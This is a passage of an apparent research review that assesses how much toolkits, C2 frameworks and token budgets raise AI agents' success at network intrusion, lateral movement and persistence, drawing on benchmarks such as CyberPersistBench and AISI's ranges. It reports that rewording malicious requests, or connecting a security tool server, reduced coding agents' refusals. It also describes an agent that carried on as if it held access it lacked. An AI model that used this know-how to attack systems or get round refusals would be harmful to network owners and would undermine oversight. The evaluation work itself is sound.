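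Three trials could miss a modest effect. Suppose the tool layer raised the chance of taking a third host from 5 to 20 per cent per run. The improved agent would still miss the third host in all three trials about half the time, and the table would show no change. The result does rule out a large and reliable effect of the tool layer on this network. The figure for the complete agent is more certain, since it took the same four hosts in every trial.

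Deng and colleagues label their main results as means of three trials, but their text gives the XBOW scores, 85 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 91 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as the best of three. The means were 83 and 89 per cent. The 85 per cent at the end of the ablation is the same best result. The two-point difference matters little beside the tool layer's gain of 14 points, which is several times the variation between trials, but on GOAD the gap between the mean and the best result could amount to one host.

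The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. They defined the two types of failure, built the agent that addresses both and designed the comparison, and the original PentestGPT came from a team with the same lead author. They ran rival agents with default settings and acknowledge that the original developers might have done better. They left Cochise out of the final comparison because it specialises in Active Directory. In their first round of tests, Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash compromised only two GOAD hosts, whereas Happe and Cito captured every domain in most of their runs with the same model. Differences in the version of Cochise, the budget or the starting position may explain the gap. Whatever the reason, the claim that PentestGPT v2 doubled what earlier systems could do on GOAD is weak. The ablation is less affected because it compares the agent with simpler versions of itself,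 although developers have little reason to tune a version they have stripped down.

A live competition in 2025 provides better evidence that the complete agent's ability is real, because it used newly released machines without published solutions. PentestGPT v2 completed 10 of 13, including all eight that the organisers rated easy or medium, but neither of the two in the hardest category. It may have failed on those two for the same reason it failed on a practice machine that used a custom protocol with no public documentation. There, the planner abandoned the correct route after three attempts because it could not distinguish an unfamiliar problem from an impossible one. Ready-made tools help least with such targets because nobody has built one for them yet.

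### Older designs and newer models

Newer models avoid some of the failures that toolkits once repaired. When Deng and colleagues ran the five older agents on XBOW, completion rates ranged from 27 to 39 per cent with GPT-4o and from 40 to 49 per cent with GPT-5. The researchers conclude that many features of these agents were workarounds for the weaknesses of earlier models. Summaries made up for short context windows, separate roles for several agents made up for poor instruction-following, and retrieved manuals made up for gaps in knowledge of security tools.

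The gap between the strongest and weakest agents narrowed, but by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes it as shrinking by more than half. Measured relative to the weakest agent's score, the gap fell from 44 to 22.5 per cent, a drop of slightly less than half, and in percentage points it fell only from 12 to 9. On the practice machines, the paper reports that the range narrowed from 4–6 to 7–8, but this leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four while the others improved. The narrowing had not continued in later tests with GPT-5.2, where four of the same agents ranged from 50 to 61 per cent on XBOW, a gap of 11 points.

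With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the raw-shell agent in the ablation completed 54 per cent of the XBOW tasks, while the four older designs completed 50, 53, 56 and 61 per cent. On GOAD, the raw-shell agent compromised two hosts and the older designs compromised one or two. With this model, most of the older designs did little or no better than a shell and a simple prompt. The new tool layer still added 14 points on web tasks, so a newer model had not made every kind of tooling redundant.

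### Taking away ready-to-use exploits

The PentestGPT v2 ablation can't isolate the effect of packaged exploits, because they are only one part of the tool layer. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating it with an agent called TermiAgent. Each target is a single host running one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent receives only the range of network addresses to search and succeeds if it obtains a shell on the host.

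TermiAgent works through a Kali machine and has an "arsenal" of 1,378 exploits from public code repositories and 1,077 from Metasploit. Code in public repositories is often hard to run because it may need a particular version of a programming language, missing libraries or undocumented steps. Mai and colleagues used a language model to read each repository, build a self-contained environment for it where needed and write a short manual. When they tried one packaged exploit for each of 30 vulnerabilities, 19 worked.

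The ablation tested the agent with Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, on 230 hosts. The agent had five attempts at each host, and one success was enough. The complete agent obtained a shell on 118 hosts (51 per cent). Without access to the packaged public exploits, it succeeded on 83 (36 per cent). Without its memory system, which selects the relevant records for each decision, it succeeded on 39 (about 17 per cent). Ready-made exploits clearly helped this model, but keeping track of the task mattered more, even on single hosts.

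Mai and colleagues do not state whether the Metasploit exploits stayed available in the exploit test. If they did, the 35 lost hosts measure what a larger collection adds to Metasploit. If the test removed the whole arsenal, the agent may still have had Metasploit on its Kali machine, but without the manuals and common interface that made it easy to use. In either case, the test did not compare having exploits with having none.

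The targets also suited the method because each had a publicly documented flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely, and public exploit code existed for all 30 flaws in the collection. Packaged exploits should help less on a network such as GOAD, where much of the work is finding accounts and exploiting weak settings. The researchers acknowledge that their hosts do not test lateral movement, privilege escalation or gathering information after the first break-in.

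Within those limits, the results suggest that a good set of exploits and a well-designed memory can make the choice of model matter little. TermiAgent compromised 137 hosts with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), 118 with the 30-billion version and 128 with DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion. With GPT-5, by far the strongest of these models in general use, it compromised only 91. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worst but still compromised 67. Ranking the models by these scores would be nearly meaningless. The harness had reduced the task to something most of the models could do, and the remaining differences may have come from how well each model suited the harness.

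### When an interface causes failures

A tool layer can also introduce errors. When Mai and colleagues ran an older agent, VulnBot, on the same hosts, it compromised 15 with DeepSeek-V3 but only 3 with GPT-5. According to the logs, GPT-5 wrote longer commands, often chaining several operations, and the part of VulnBot that runs commands could not handle them. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that GPT-5 was the weaker attacker.

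Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in Tinyctfer, a harness built on the coding agent Claude Code. It requires the model to test vulnerabilities by writing Python scripts instead of typing commands. Tinyctfer scored lower than Claude Code with a plain Kali terminal, although both used the same underlying model. In one challenge, the terminal returned the website's message explaining why an attempt had failed. Tinyctfer recorded only that the website had blocked the attempt, so the model didn't get the explanation it needed.

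These results make the 14-point gain from the tool layer in PentestGPT v2 harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues also used XBOW challenges, yet plain coding agents did well on them and a smaller tool set made little difference. The results may differ because the raw-shell agent in the ablation had a crude memory, while commercial coding agents manage long tasks well even without security tools. A commercial agent might also recover from a badly formed command by itself. Deng and colleagues did not test their tool layer on such an agent, so the layer may add less than 14 points to a well-built one.

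The contents of a tool layer matter as much as its form. Some harnesses did better when Peng and colleagues removed their knowledge bases. Cruiser improved most, from 42 to 57, largely because its example passwords had kept the agent from trying others. Ready-made material helped most when it was tested code for a particular known flaw. In the challenge that required a known exploit, about 57 per cent of runs identified the right vulnerability but failed to build a working attack. A packaged exploit that fits the target supplies the missing attack. The harness that ran tested exploit scripts directly against each page solved this challenge, but failed it after the researchers removed the scripts.

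### A coding agent with the HexStrike tool server

The largest reported gain from ready-made tools comes from *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the misuse of ordinary coding agents rather than penetration-testing systems. The test network had three Linux machines: a workstation where the agent ran, an administration server and a web server. The agent received 26 malicious tasks that each required a sequence of steps, including privilege escalation followed by lateral movement. Fixed programs, not another language model, checked whether each attack had worked.

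In one experiment, Luo and colleagues ran Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, on Claude Sonnet 4. They then repeated the tasks with Cursor connected to HexStrike AI, a server that gives a model access to professional security tools through MCP. They report that success on the first attempt rose by 53.85% and the share of tasks on which the agent acted at all rose by 80.77%. With five attempts per task, the increases were 38.46% and 65.38%. They do not give the starting levels, but the increases are almost certainly in percentage points, because each corresponds to a whole number of the 26 tasks. The agent would then have succeeded on 14 more tasks on the first attempt.

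The comparison is simple, with one model, one agent and a tool server that is either connected or not, but it is weaker evidence for the tools than it looks because the agent also refused far less often with HexStrike. If the figures are percentage points, the agent acted on 21 more of the 26 tasks with HexStrike, so it acted on at most 5 without it. At least 9 of its successes with HexStrike therefore came on tasks it had not tried on its first attempt without it. Because it refused those tasks, that attempt doesn't show whether it could have completed them without the tools.

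Other results in the study suggest that unwillingness to act was often the main obstacle. Without HexStrike, Cursor with a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted on 8 of the 26 tasks and completed 7 of those 8. Rewording the request for several other agents, without adding any tools, raised success on these tasks by an average of 11 points. A tool server might have a similar effect if its professional descriptions make an attack look like authorised security work. The test shows that connecting HexStrike made this agent much more dangerous in practice, but not how much of the increase came from better attacks. Measuring that would require a version of the model that rarely refuses, such as the one OpenAI's policy prescribes for its own evaluations.

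### The missing test of Metasploit and Sliver

There seems to be no published controlled comparison of one model with and without Metasploit, or with and without Sliver, even though researchers have connected language models to Metasploit for years. AutoAttacker, a system from 2024, used a model to operate Metasploit. Mai and colleagues describe it as able to carry out parts of an attack when given the route, but unable to plan a complete one. Because AutoAttacker used an earlier generation of models, it is a poor guide to what Metasploit adds to a current one.

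Existing studies can stand in for parts of the Metasploit comparison. TermiAgent estimates the effect of packaged exploits, but only for a small model, documented flaws and the initial break-in. PentestGPT v2 estimates the effect of typed interfaces, but only in combination with documentation and with tools unrelated to Metasploit. Neither covers Metasploit's session handling or post-exploitation modules, which are the parts most relevant to lateral movement. HexStrike has the right design, comparing runs with and without the tools, but its result doesn't separate ability from willingness.

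A direct test would need at least three conditions, because a standard Kali shell already includes Metasploit. Evaluators could run the same model in a shell without Metasploit, in the usual shell with it installed, and in a shell with a typed interface to it. Comparing the first two results would show how much the exploit library and session handling help, and comparing the last two would show how much the model gains from not having to operate the program by hand. A model that scores the same with Metasploit installed as without it, but much higher with the interface, has a capability gap that better software can repair.

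There is even less evidence on Sliver. None of the three studies tested its implants, its list of compromised machines or its routes through one machine to another. The memory in PentestGPT v2 is a reasonable substitute for the list, and its gain of one GOAD host suggests that such bookkeeping could help. That result doesn't show the net effect of a C2 framework, because an agent can also make errors in running the implants. A useful comparison would need a network where some machines can be reached only through others, and where the agent must control enough machines that keeping track of them is part of the difficulty.

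## Agents that operate implants, and the evidence on persistence

A C2 framework can help an agent only after an implant is running on the target machine. The implant has to start under the right account and connect back to the server, and much can go wrong at this stage. In some tests the agent must arrange this itself, as in Mamun and colleagues' tests of lateral movement, which used Caldera's implants on a Windows network. Most tests of AI agents don't measure whether the access would last.

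### Two attacks with Caldera's implants

The test network was an isolated Active Directory range with several subnets. In the first scenario, the agent starts with limited rights on a workstation where an administrator is logged in, and nine tasks lead from there to a protected file on another machine. The agent has to prepare the workstation, deploy an implant, obtain the administrator's credentials, start an implant under the administrator's account and read the file. It then has to remove its tools and restore the original settings. In the second scenario, which has ten tasks, the agent starts with administrator rights on one server, passes through an intermediate machine and must gain a domain administrator's rights before it can read the file.

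Five of the scored tasks, two in the first scenario and three in the second, are complete only when a new implant is active. Three of the five also require the implant to run under a more privileged account.

In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, a September 2026 analysis of the same system, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) explain that the models wrote their own abilities (the small actions that implants carry out), so Caldera provided little more than a channel to each machine. A success in these tests is therefore stronger evidence of the model's skill than it would be if Caldera's planner had chosen actions from its library.

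Mamun and colleagues ran five models in three modes. In the expert mode, a human specialist who had already solved the scenario by hand supplied the tasks and a check for each one. In the self-planned mode, the model divided the objective into tasks and set its own criteria for success. In the autonomous mode, the model received only the objective and whatever it could see from its starting machine, so it had to explore the network and map its machines, accounts and credentials before it could plan.

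The table shows the tasks completed and the total number of tasks in each model's best run.

| Model | Scenario 1: expert | Scenario 1: self-planned | Scenario 1: autonomous | Scenario 2: expert | Scenario 2: self-planned | Scenario 2: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
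| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

With the expert plan, three models completed all nine tasks in the first scenario, in 17 to 33 minutes. These models could evidently deploy implants, switch accounts and reach another machine when a person had planned the steps. In the second scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks, and Lohrasbi and colleagues report that no agent with the expert plan reached the last three. The two best runs therefore seem to have stopped at the seventh task, which required a new implant under a more privileged account.

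DeepSeek's results are a poor measure of its ability. It had trouble deploying and connecting the implant, but repeated errors from the online service that ran the model also contributed to the missing results.

### Task lists that the agents wrote themselves

The percentages can't be compared across modes, because only the expert mode has a fixed list of tasks. In the other two modes, each agent wrote its own list of 9 to 20 tasks for the same objective. In the first scenario, Gemini completed 33 per cent of the tasks with the expert plan and 56 per cent with its own plan, but it may have given itself easier tasks.

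An agent can complete a high percentage of tasks without reaching its goal. In the autonomous mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks in the first scenario but did not gain access to the final target. With its own plan, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 and read the protected file. It missed the task of obtaining the administrator's credentials, which its plan treated as necessary, but found another way in after several failed attempts. Mamun and colleagues list this run as 19 out of 20 in one table and as 100 per cent in another, with a note that the success was unusual.

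The Opus and Sonnet runs have similar scores, 95 and 80 per cent, but someone assessing danger would count the Opus run as a success and the Sonnet run as a failure. Comparing runs by whether they reached the final goal would be more informative. With the expert plan, three of the five models reached the protected file in the first scenario. The Opus run is the only one without an expert plan that Mamun and colleagues describe as reaching it. This suggests that the expert plan helped, but the evidence is thin because the figures come from selected runs.

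Each figure in the table is the best of several runs, and the researchers don't report how many. If a model completed the whole scenario in 30 per cent of its runs, the chance of at least one complete run would be 66 per cent with three runs and 97 per cent with ten, so a model could look better because it had more runs. The researchers also mention results as low as 0 out of 20, which the tables of best runs leave out. The table gives a rough idea of what each model can do at its best, but not of how often it would succeed.

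### The cost of deploying an implant

In one run, deploying a single implant took nine attempts, 11 minutes and about 53,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Some attempts failed because the target machine couldn't interpret the command. Others failed because the validator, the second instance of the model that judges each task, found too little evidence that the implant had started. The fastest complete run finished all nine tasks in 17 minutes with about 129,000 tokens.

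Attempts to steal credentials caused even longer delays. In the autonomous mode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried 15 times to obtain the administrator's credentials and failed, using about 260,000 tokens. In a run with its own plan, it spent 29 minutes on a similar search, then carried on as if it had the access it needed. It tried an old password on a new machine, but the password didn't work, and the run ended short of the goal. A C2 server could have listed the machines under the agent's control, but it would not have made the password valid.

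A framework is also fully useful only if the model, or additional software around it, can operate it correctly. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, built an agent that works mainly through Metasploit and found that language models often gave the names of modules that don't exist. They added a component that compares each name with a list of 3,253 real modules and substitutes the closest match.

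### What held the runs back

Lohrasbi and colleagues tried to find out why the Caldera runs stalled. They gave a panel of five other language models the complete log of the best run for each available combination of model, scenario and mode. Each panel member had to name one main cause. All five returned a usable answer for 29 runs, 23 of them from the four models that the researchers compared most closely.

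In the first scenario, when the models followed the expert plan, the panel most often attributed failures to execution, such as badly formed commands and failed implant deployments. When the four models wrote their own plans, the panel attributed failures to planning every time, with at least four of five votes. The pattern roughly reversed in the second scenario. The most common diagnoses with the expert plan were poor planning and failure to change course after an error. When the models wrote their own plans, the most common diagnosis was execution, and the recurring obstacle was deploying an implant.

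This complicates the earlier conclusion that agents have more trouble carrying out and checking steps than forming a plan. An agent given an expert plan has less planning to do, so its failures are more likely to be in execution. Without such a plan, agents had serious trouble planning in several settings. The runs contained both capability gaps and complexity barriers, as Deng and colleagues use those terms. A tool that launches implants reliably would have removed one common obstacle, but many agents would still have relied on credentials they had never confirmed.

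The validator was another source of error. In every setting, at least 72 per cent of the panel's judgments were that the validator or the surrounding framework had contributed to the problems. In some runs the validator accepted the start of a process as proof that an implant was working, even though the implant had not connected to the server. An evaluator can check whether an implant has connected by looking at the C2 server's own list, without using a language model.

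Some of the task counts may therefore be too high. The counts for the expert mode are more reliable, because Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict in those runs against the logs by hand. They don't report a similar check for the other two modes, where the agents also set their own criteria.

The panel's diagnoses are uncertain because no human experts labelled the runs for comparison, and at least four of the five panel members agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs. Selecting the best runs also leaves out whatever stopped the weaker ones. Neither study had a condition without Caldera, so it is impossible to tell whether the implants' benefit to the agents outweighed the work of deploying them.

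### Three meanings of maintained access

These tests required agents to gain access and use it, but both scenarios end with the agent removing its tools. Nobody checked whether the access would have lasted. Reports of "maintained access" can refer to any of three results:

- **A callback** is a single report from an implant to its server. It shows that the implant ran and could reach the server at that moment.
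- **A lasting session** stays open until the end of the run. It shows that the agent kept control under the conditions of the test, which may not have included any interruption.
- **Persistence** requires access to survive an interruption, such as a restart or a password change, which the evaluators have to cause.

Many evaluations don't measure persistence separately. The agent that Li and colleagues built carries out reconnaissance, exploitation and data exfiltration, but persistence is not one of its stages. It needs a Metasploit session only long enough to take a file. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing, counts post-exploitation as successful if the agent gains either higher privileges or persistence. An agent can succeed by gaining privileges without lasting access, so the score doesn't measure persistence on its own.

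Two benchmarks deliberately interrupt the agent's access. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) restarts some machines during a long attack on a network. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent on a compromised machine and tests only whether it can make its access last.

| Test | Callback | Lasting session | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera tests | Checked for five tasks | Needed for later tasks, but not scored | Not tested |
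| APT-Agent | Needs a working session | Needed until the file is taken | Not tested |
| AgentCyberRange | Checks for a file on the machine instead | Needed to reach deeper machines, but not scored | Some restarts, but no separate score |
| CyberPersistBench | Checked or replaced by a new login | Not the aim of the test | Checked after each interruption |

### Restarts in AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange has one set of tasks on web applications and another on post-exploitation. The second set has eight networks with 156 machines, of which 43 are on the intended attack paths and the rest are decoys or supporting services. The agent receives the addresses of the entry points and must compromise as many machines as it can within 500 steps and two hours.

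Liu and colleagues test persistence by periodically restarting some machines, so the agent needs a route it can recover. They list persistence as a technique for only one of the eight networks. That network has 20 machines, six of them on the intended route, and also tests privilege escalation, lateral movement, credential search and defence evasion. A poor result could therefore come from difficulty with any of these techniques, not just persistence.

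The scoring can't isolate persistence either. After compromising a machine, the agent leaves a file there as proof. The verifier checks each machine at intervals and counts it as compromised once it finds the file. Suppose one agent compromises four machines and loses three after a restart, while another compromises the same four and keeps them all. Both agents score four if the verifier found the files before the restart. Losing a machine lowers the score only if the agent needed it to reach others.

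The instructions also encourage agents to spread quickly, because reaching more machines with ordinary user access usually earns more than gaining full control of one. An agent following this advice has little reason to use steps on making its access durable, unless a restart cuts off its route. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that AgentCyberRange doesn't specifically measure whether access survives, even though some of its machines restart.

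All the agents had the same attacker machine, with tools like those in Kali Linux. These included Metasploit, scanners, password tools, remote-access programs and software for routing traffic through one machine to another, and the agents could install more. The published list doesn't include Sliver or Caldera. The tools are therefore similar to those in a bare-shell condition, although the harnesses were commercial coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

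GPT-5.5 with Codex did best. Given only the entry points, it compromised an average of 31.7 per cent of the scored targets over three attempts, compared with 5.7 to 15 per cent for the other five systems. The 15 per cent figure, for Claude Opus 4.7, excludes 12 refusals. When the instructions also described the network and its specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3 per cent with the same tools.

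The agents relied mainly on a basic web client and Python scripts, and used Metasploit only occasionally. GPT-5.5 failed to attack a service with Metasploit in one attempt, but succeeded in another by writing its own exploit. This is one case, but it shows that when an agent succeeds on a machine with Metasploit installed, Metasploit may not be the reason.

Liu and colleagues also gave PentestGPT v2, a specialised harness, a task that none of the other agents had solved. To solve it, the agent had to search a compromised company wiki for credentials that would open the next system. PentestGPT v2 failed as well, because it didn't search thoroughly for credentials or build on its partial progress. One task isn't enough to tell how it would do on the whole benchmark.

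### Making access survive a restart

CyberPersistBench gives much clearer evidence, because the agent doesn't have to break in first. In each of its 203 main tasks, the agent starts with limited access to a compromised machine and must make that access last by using a feature of the operating system or an installed application. Many tasks supply a harmless test program that must keep reporting back. The researchers wrote solutions in advance to confirm that every task was possible.

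After the agent finishes, the evaluator revokes its original access and interrupts the machine in ways the agent doesn't know in advance, such as stopping the program, restarting a service or rebooting. After each interruption, the evaluator sends a new random value and checks that the program returns it, so an old log entry can't pass as proof. Other tasks require a successful new login instead. The machine's legitimate services must also keep working.

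The score has six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the strongest and weakest of the five models, using the same simple harness. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Level | What the evaluator checks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The files or settings have the correct form | 74.9 | 47.8 |
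| 2 | The system has accepted and registered them | 56.2 | 36.0 |
| 3 | The access works under normal conditions | 48.3 | 29.1 |
| 4 | It still works without the original credentials | 46.3 | 28.6 |
| 5 | It returns after a service restarts or a program stops | 45.8 | 28.6 |
| 6 | It returns after a reboot or similar reset | 44.8 | 28.1 |
| **Overall** | **All checks pass, including those on legitimate services** | **42.4** | **27.6** |

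Most failures came before the evaluator interrupted anything. The largest drop was between writing the files and getting the system to accept them. Access that worked at level 3 usually lasted. Across the five models, 92 to 97 per cent of tasks that passed level 3 also passed level 6.

However, that doesn't mean an intruder who gains control will usually keep it. The task instructions specify that the agent's access must survive and which mechanism it should use. In an open-ended attack, an agent would have to think of persistence on its own, decide that it was worth the effort and choose a method. CyberPersistBench measures whether a model can establish persistence once those decisions have been made, so its success rates may be higher than those in a complete attack. But each attempt was limited to 40 turns, and a longer limit might have raised the benchmark's success rates.

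Turning on security controls cut the five models' success rates from 19 to 41 per cent down to 5.5 to 13.3 per cent on 128 tasks that had suitable controls. Chen and colleagues observed that agents often treated a refusal by the security system as an ordinary error and repeated nearly the same action. The controls were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how agents would fare against a defender who investigates and responds.

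### How much the harness changed persistence

Chen and colleagues also ran three of the models in commercial coding harnesses. They report gains of 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points and conclude that better tooling can't make up for the models' limited understanding of operating systems. However, they excluded tasks that the harnesses' safety rules blocked in all three attempts, which weakens the comparison.

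| Model and commercial harness | Successes with the simple harness | Successes with the commercial harness | Reported change | Change if blocked tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 86 of 203 | 81 of 181 | +2.4 points | −2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | 82 of 203 | 86 of 197 | +3.3 points | +2.0 points |
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Code | 64 of 203 | 66 of 203 | +1.0 point | +1.0 point |

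GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks with Codex, but its percentage rose because the total number of tasks fell by 22. Counting the blocked tasks as failures is an imperfect solution because it mixes willingness with ability. A fair test of ability would compare both harnesses on the same 181 tasks, but the published totals don't allow this.

The Claude Code harness helped with the early work, raising the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote correct files from 62.1 to 78.7 per cent, but much of this advantage disappeared at later levels. These harnesses were designed for general programming. A tool that registered the files with the operating system and checked the result would address the step where the agents' success rate fell most. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the broad conclusion that tooling can't compensate for the models' weaknesses.

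### The untested effect of a C2 framework

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a C2 framework on persistence. The Caldera tests include a framework but never check persistence, while CyberPersistBench checks persistence but has no C2 condition. AgentCyberRange combines restarts with Metasploit, but it gives every agent the same tools and doesn't score persistence separately.

In many CyberPersistBench tasks, the test program plays a similar role to an implant, because it is ready to run and reports back to the evaluator. Even the best model still failed more than half of the tasks. A C2 framework that supplied only an implant might therefore leave most of the difficult work to the model. A framework that could reliably install the implant permanently could help much more, but MITRE's catalogue entry for Sliver lists no persistence techniques.

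Keeping track of machines could matter more when the agent has to control several at once. CyberPersistBench has 65 additional tasks in which the targets are on other machines that the agent can reach only through designated routes. GPT-5.6 Sol ran programs on at least one target in 65 per cent of these tasks and on every target in 34 per cent. It passed every check in 29 per cent. Most of the drop from 65 to 29 per cent came from failures to extend control to all the targets, which is closer to the work a C2 framework is meant to simplify. But many of these tasks also require the agent to handle temporary credentials and different settings on each machine, and a list of active implants would solve neither problem.

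These tasks could be used to compare a shell directly with a C2 framework. Running the framework with and without its persistence functions would separate the effect of those functions from that of the implants and the record-keeping. The instructions should let the agent choose the method, because otherwise the test can't show whether the framework helps it choose one.

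## Whether stronger models still need a toolkit

Some researchers expect stronger models to gradually learn to do what a toolkit does for them, so the advantage of having one may be temporary. Bare-shell scores have improved a great deal since late 2025, which is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because the published results of most of the recent tests include no toolkit score for comparison.

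### The Equifax simulation with and without Incalmo

The researchers who introduced Incalmo tested it on ten cyber ranges, one of which imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit agency. The intruders exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, months after the flaw became public. On the range, the agent has to find the company's web servers, break into one, discover credentials there and use them to copy data from 48 databases that it can't reach directly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of two Claude models on this range.

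Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a shell on Kali Linux, never found the target network. It searched its own attack machine for useful files, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped. With the Incalmo toolkit, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. It instructed the toolkit to scan the network and then move to a web server, and the toolkit supplied and ran the exploit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the task from a shell. It scanned the first server in about two minutes, recognised the Struts application, recalled the flaw without looking it up and wrote a working exploit. It then found access keys on the web server and used them to reach the databases behind it.

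Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and problem-solving ability to carry it out. This may overstate the older model's planning ability. Its first mistake in the shell was not looking for other machines, which is a planning mistake. Incalmo's short menu includes a function for scanning a network, so a model using it gets a hint about where to begin.

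Sonnet 4.5 succeeded from the shell in only two of five trials. On five of the nine ranges Anthropic tried, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier quotes Anthropic's main announcement, in which the company claims success without the toolkit on "a minority of the networks". This is still a change from the tests that Incalmo's developers ran, in which, according to Anthropic, models fully compromised five of ten networks with Incalmo and failed almost completely without it.

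### What two successes in five can show

A model that succeeds in two of five trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent, based on the exact 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true rate were 5 per cent, only about one in 40 sets of five trials would have two or more successes, and if it were 85 per cent, two or fewer would be about as rare.

Anthropic's comparison includes no runs of Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it is unknown how much the toolkit would raise the newer model's success rate. Even assuming the model would succeed every time with Incalmo, the gain could be anywhere from 15 percentage points, which would mean it hardly needs the toolkit, to 95, which would mean it can do almost nothing without it.

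The count is also weak evidence that the newer model is better. If Sonnet 3.5 had failed in five shell trials and the two models were equally able, chance alone would give both successes to Sonnet 4.5 about 22 per cent of the time. The details of the runs are stronger evidence. Sonnet 4.5 recognised an application, recalled its flaw and wrote a working exploit, which a model doesn't do by luck, so it clearly had abilities that the older model hadn't shown. The trials don't show how reliably it could use them.

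They also leave open how far those abilities extend, because the Struts flaw is famous and had been public for more than eight years. Anthropic attributes the success to the model instantly recognizing a known vulnerability and reproducing an existing exploit. A packaged exploit in Metasploit serves much the same purpose. The model had probably learned part of a toolkit's contents from its training data, which stops at a certain date. A toolkit's maintainers can add an exploit for a flaw disclosed last week, whereas a model without internet access would have to work one out.

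### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested successive models on a longer attack. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack.

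Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway, which leaves plenty of room for a toolkit to help.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in three of ten. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

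*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses AISI's data from The Last Ones and describes the setup. The agents worked from Kali Linux with some extra security tools, in a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. When the record of a run grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The software reported whether the agent had finished the whole attack, but gave no hints about partial progress. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

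This is close to a bare-shell condition. The summaries are a modest form of memory, which a strict bare shell would exclude, but nothing around the model planned the attack or turned a short request into a series of commands. So by spring 2026, the best models could sometimes complete a long attack across several machines without an abstraction layer such as Incalmo. AISI did not run the same models with such a layer, so its results can't show how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with one.

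The range was also an easy target in some respects. It had no active defenders, and an agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.

### More tokens in place of better tools

A model that lacks a tool can sometimes make up for it with more attempts, so the token budget affects how necessary the tool appears. AISI saw this with GPT-5.5 on a separate set of single tasks, six of which AISI estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time.

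The same thing could happen in a comparison between a shell and a toolkit. Suppose a model needs 60 million tokens to finish an attack from a shell and 10 million with a toolkit. With a limit of 20 million tokens, it would succeed only with the toolkit, but with a limit of 100 million it would succeed both ways. The toolkit's measured advantage would fall from 100 percentage points to zero solely because the token limit changed.

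AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. Tests with small budgets may therefore understate how far these models get in the shell and make their toolkits look more necessary than they are. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a function of tokens used and comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models that they analysed were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as level if its rate of improvement at the end is below one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens:

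rate = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log₁₀(2)

Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a model is level if the second 50 million tokens add less than 0.3 points. Each of the 32 steps is worth 3.1 points, so one extra step in one of a model's five runs raises its average by 0.6. "Level" therefore means that no run gained a step in the second half of its budget. Because "still improving" could mean that only one run gained one step, the label alone is little help in predicting how much a larger budget would add.

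### A hardened network with no planted route

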